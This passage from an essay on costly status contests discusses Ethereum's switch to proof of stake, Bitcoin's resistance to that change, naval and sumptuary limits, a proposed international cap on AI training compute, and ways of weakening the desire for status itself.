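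The conclusion changes when a few students are far more able than the rest. Effort is a small burden for these superstars, and Xiao finds that what they lose from a lottery can outweigh what everyone else gains. He suggests this might explain why graduate schools choose on merit while schools for younger children more often use lotteries. The example also assumes that the effort benefits nobody. If studying makes people more productive, a lottery that reduces studying also reduces productivity, and the calculation leaves out that loss.

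The largest known saving from a change of rules came from Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Until September 2022, its miners competed by using electricity to make guesses, as bitcoin miners still do. Since the switch, known as the Merge, people who want to update the record must deposit some of the currency. The software chooses among them at random, and anyone who cheats can lose the deposit. Participants with a larger share of the deposits are more likely to be chosen, so they still compete. But honest participants get their deposits back and lose only what the money could have earned elsewhere, while miners can't recover the electricity they use.

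According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Ethereum's power demand has fallen from about 2.4 gigawatts before its switch to proof of stake to about 0.90 megawatts now. Deposits have grown considerably since the switch, but electricity use has not gone back up. *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping* (Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues, 2026) puts current demand at only 0.415 megawatts. That figure is a lower bound because the study counted only machines that its software could contact. The study also estimated about 60 watts per machine, where Cambridge estimated 105. By either estimate, demand has fallen by well over 99.9 per cent.

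The worldwide saving took longer, because the miners still owned their machines. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 41 per cent of Ethereum's mining power moved briefly to other currencies, and that at least 12 per cent was still mining them more than five months later. Those miners were sharing much smaller rewards, and their income per guess had fallen to about an eighth of its earlier level. Some told online forums that they were betting on future prices or using the heat at home. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their graphics chips to AI and other computing.

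### Why Bitcoin kept mining

In 2022 Greenpeace and other campaigners asked Bitcoin's developers to make the same change. Writing the code would have been easy, according to The Conversation, but everyone on the network would have had to install it. At the time a miner needed about $1.8 million of hardware to win one reward a week, and machines built for Bitcoin have almost no other use.

Nobody can order such a change either. Fortune (2022) reported that Bitcoin has no fixed vote threshold for agreement, only a general consensus among developers, miners and the people who run the software. If only some of them switched, the currency would split in two and the mining version would continue. The Conversation expected that version to keep the name and its richest supporters. A 2016 proposal to relieve congestion on the network had already divided the community, and most users stayed with the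 slower system.

Almost from the start, Ethereum's developers had promised to stop using mining, and miners knew the change was coming. Bitcoin's supporters tend to regard mining as the source of its security. Christian Catalini, founder of the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, called them "extremely conservative" in Popular Science's *Why Bitcoin won’t go green any time soon*. He added that the two currencies serve different purposes and hardly compete, so Ethereum's success put little pressure on Bitcoin to change. The article also noted that Ethereum's new method is, in theory, more vulnerable to some kinds of attack.

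Contest theory also suggests that rivals may well support a change that makes their contest cheaper for them, but have good reason to block one that gives the prize to somebody else. Bitcoin miners would all profit if each of them made half as many guesses, but the campaigners asked for a rule that would reward people who deposit coins instead and make miners unnecessary. *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability* (De Vries, 2022), written while regulators were considering limits on the networks' electricity use, discusses how other currencies might repeat the Merge.

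### Ceilings on ships, silk and chips

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the signatories largely stopped building new ones for ten years. The treaty fixed the ratios between their fleets, so countries that still cared about their relative strength could keep their places for much less money. Battleships suited a treaty because they took years to build and were hard to hide.

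The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers to 10,000 tons but not how many a country could build. The naval powers soon competed to build cruisers up to that limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers of Britain, the United States and Japan. But many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then built the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size for a battleship.

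A cap on one kind of spending saves less when rivals have a good substitute for it. Suppose two rivals in Tullock's contest each spend 25 on battleships to win a prize of 100, then agree to spend no more than 5 each on them. If money spent on cruisers is just as effective, each rival spends 20 on cruisers and the agreement saves nothing. If it is half as effective, each rival spends 15 on cruisers, which brings its total to 20 instead of 25. Each rival's total stays at 5 only if money spent on cruisers is at most a fifth as effective as money spent on battleships.

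Limits on personal display ran into the same difficulty. Medieval and early modern governments passed sumptuary laws, which restricted what people could wear or eat. Kim notes that scholars often see these laws as attempts to encourage thrift, but many also protected the standing of the people at the top. In 1574 Elizabeth I's government reserved purple silk and sable for the royal family and the highest nobles, which probably made both more desirable. Tarko thinks governments prop up official hierarchies of this kind. Parliament abolished England's clothing laws in 1604. Kim's warning about luxury taxes also applies to sumptuary laws, because fashions have usually changed by the time a government has listed the fashionable goods.

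Some AI safety campaigners have proposed an international ceiling on the computing power that developers may use. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, but developers whose models exceed it only take on extra duties. A ceiling would need an agreed quantity to limit, a way to check it, and rules covering every country able to build large data centres. Counting chips looks feasible, because one company makes most of the advanced ones and big data centres draw a lot of power. Checking what the chips were doing would be harder, since inspectors would have to tell a secret training run from ordinary work for customers.

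The effect of a cap depends heavily on what it limits. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations per training run would still allow a company with a million H100 chips to do about a hundred runs of that size a year. A limit on the number of chips would restrict experiments and customer services as well as training, but developers would resist it much more strongly.

Under a cap on computing, developers could still compete through better algorithms, as navies competed by building cruisers once battleships were capped. If Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is right about how much algorithms have contributed to recent progress, money spent on them is probably a good deal more than a fifth as effective as money spent on computing. Suppose algorithmic improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten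 years, which a single H100 could do in roughly two months. To keep that ability out of reach, the signatories would have to lower the ceiling every year until it covered machines that small companies own. Algorithms also spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and inspectors can't count them.

A cap on chips would not stop algorithms from improving, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to prevent dangerous models. It matters less if the purpose is to save resources, because a fixed number of chips uses about the same electricity however good the algorithms become. Rivals would then compete for researchers, and some of their discoveries would benefit everyone.

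Countries would also have to agree on shares. American officials have said they want as large a lead as possible over China, so equal ceilings would disappoint them. China might accept a smaller share only until it felt strong enough to refuse, as Japan did. A ceiling would also fix the supply of permits to run chips. If governments gave the permits to existing owners, those owners would collect the scarcity rent, while an auction would give it to the public.

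### Changing the desire itself

All these remedies leave people wanting to be ahead. Keynes hoped that this desire would lose its respectability, and Kim suggests that a luxury tax could help by showing that most people disapprove of ostentation. People who privately found it vulgar might then feel free to say so, and others would show off less as they met with more disapproval. The rate could be low, since the tax would work by signaling disapproval. But Kim concedes that the tax could backfire if people felt that paying it entitled them to show off.

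Drugs, brain implants or genetic changes might one day weaken the desire for status directly. This could work well for someone who merely compares cars, because a person who no longer cared about rank would stop competing and miss nothing. It wouldn't help with place-value goods such as lawyers, which people need whether or not they care about status. It also wouldn't end the rivalry unless nearly everyone took part, since a small minority who kept the desire could outgrow the rest.

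The first ethical objection concerns consent. An adult might choose such a treatment much as a monk chooses to give up property, but parents or governments might choose it for people who couldn't refuse. Rulers would have reason to want subjects who didn't mind being at the bottom. Kim argues that even a tax meant to steer people towards better tastes insults their ability to run their own lives, and warns that authoritarian governments could use luxury taxes to stir up hatred of the rich. Altering people's brains to change their tastes would be far more intrusive than a tax.

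The desire for standing also does some good. Adam Smith thought that people exaggerate how happy wealth will make them, and that this illusion "keeps in continual motion the industry of mankind". That defence weakens once machines do the work. People might still value ambition as part of who they are, and feel that a treatment to reduce it had turned them into someone else instead of curing them.

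Consent is less of a problem with AI agents, because developers could train them from the start not to care about rank, without overriding anything they already wanted. This would remove one possible source of rivalry, but the agents' owners would still compete.
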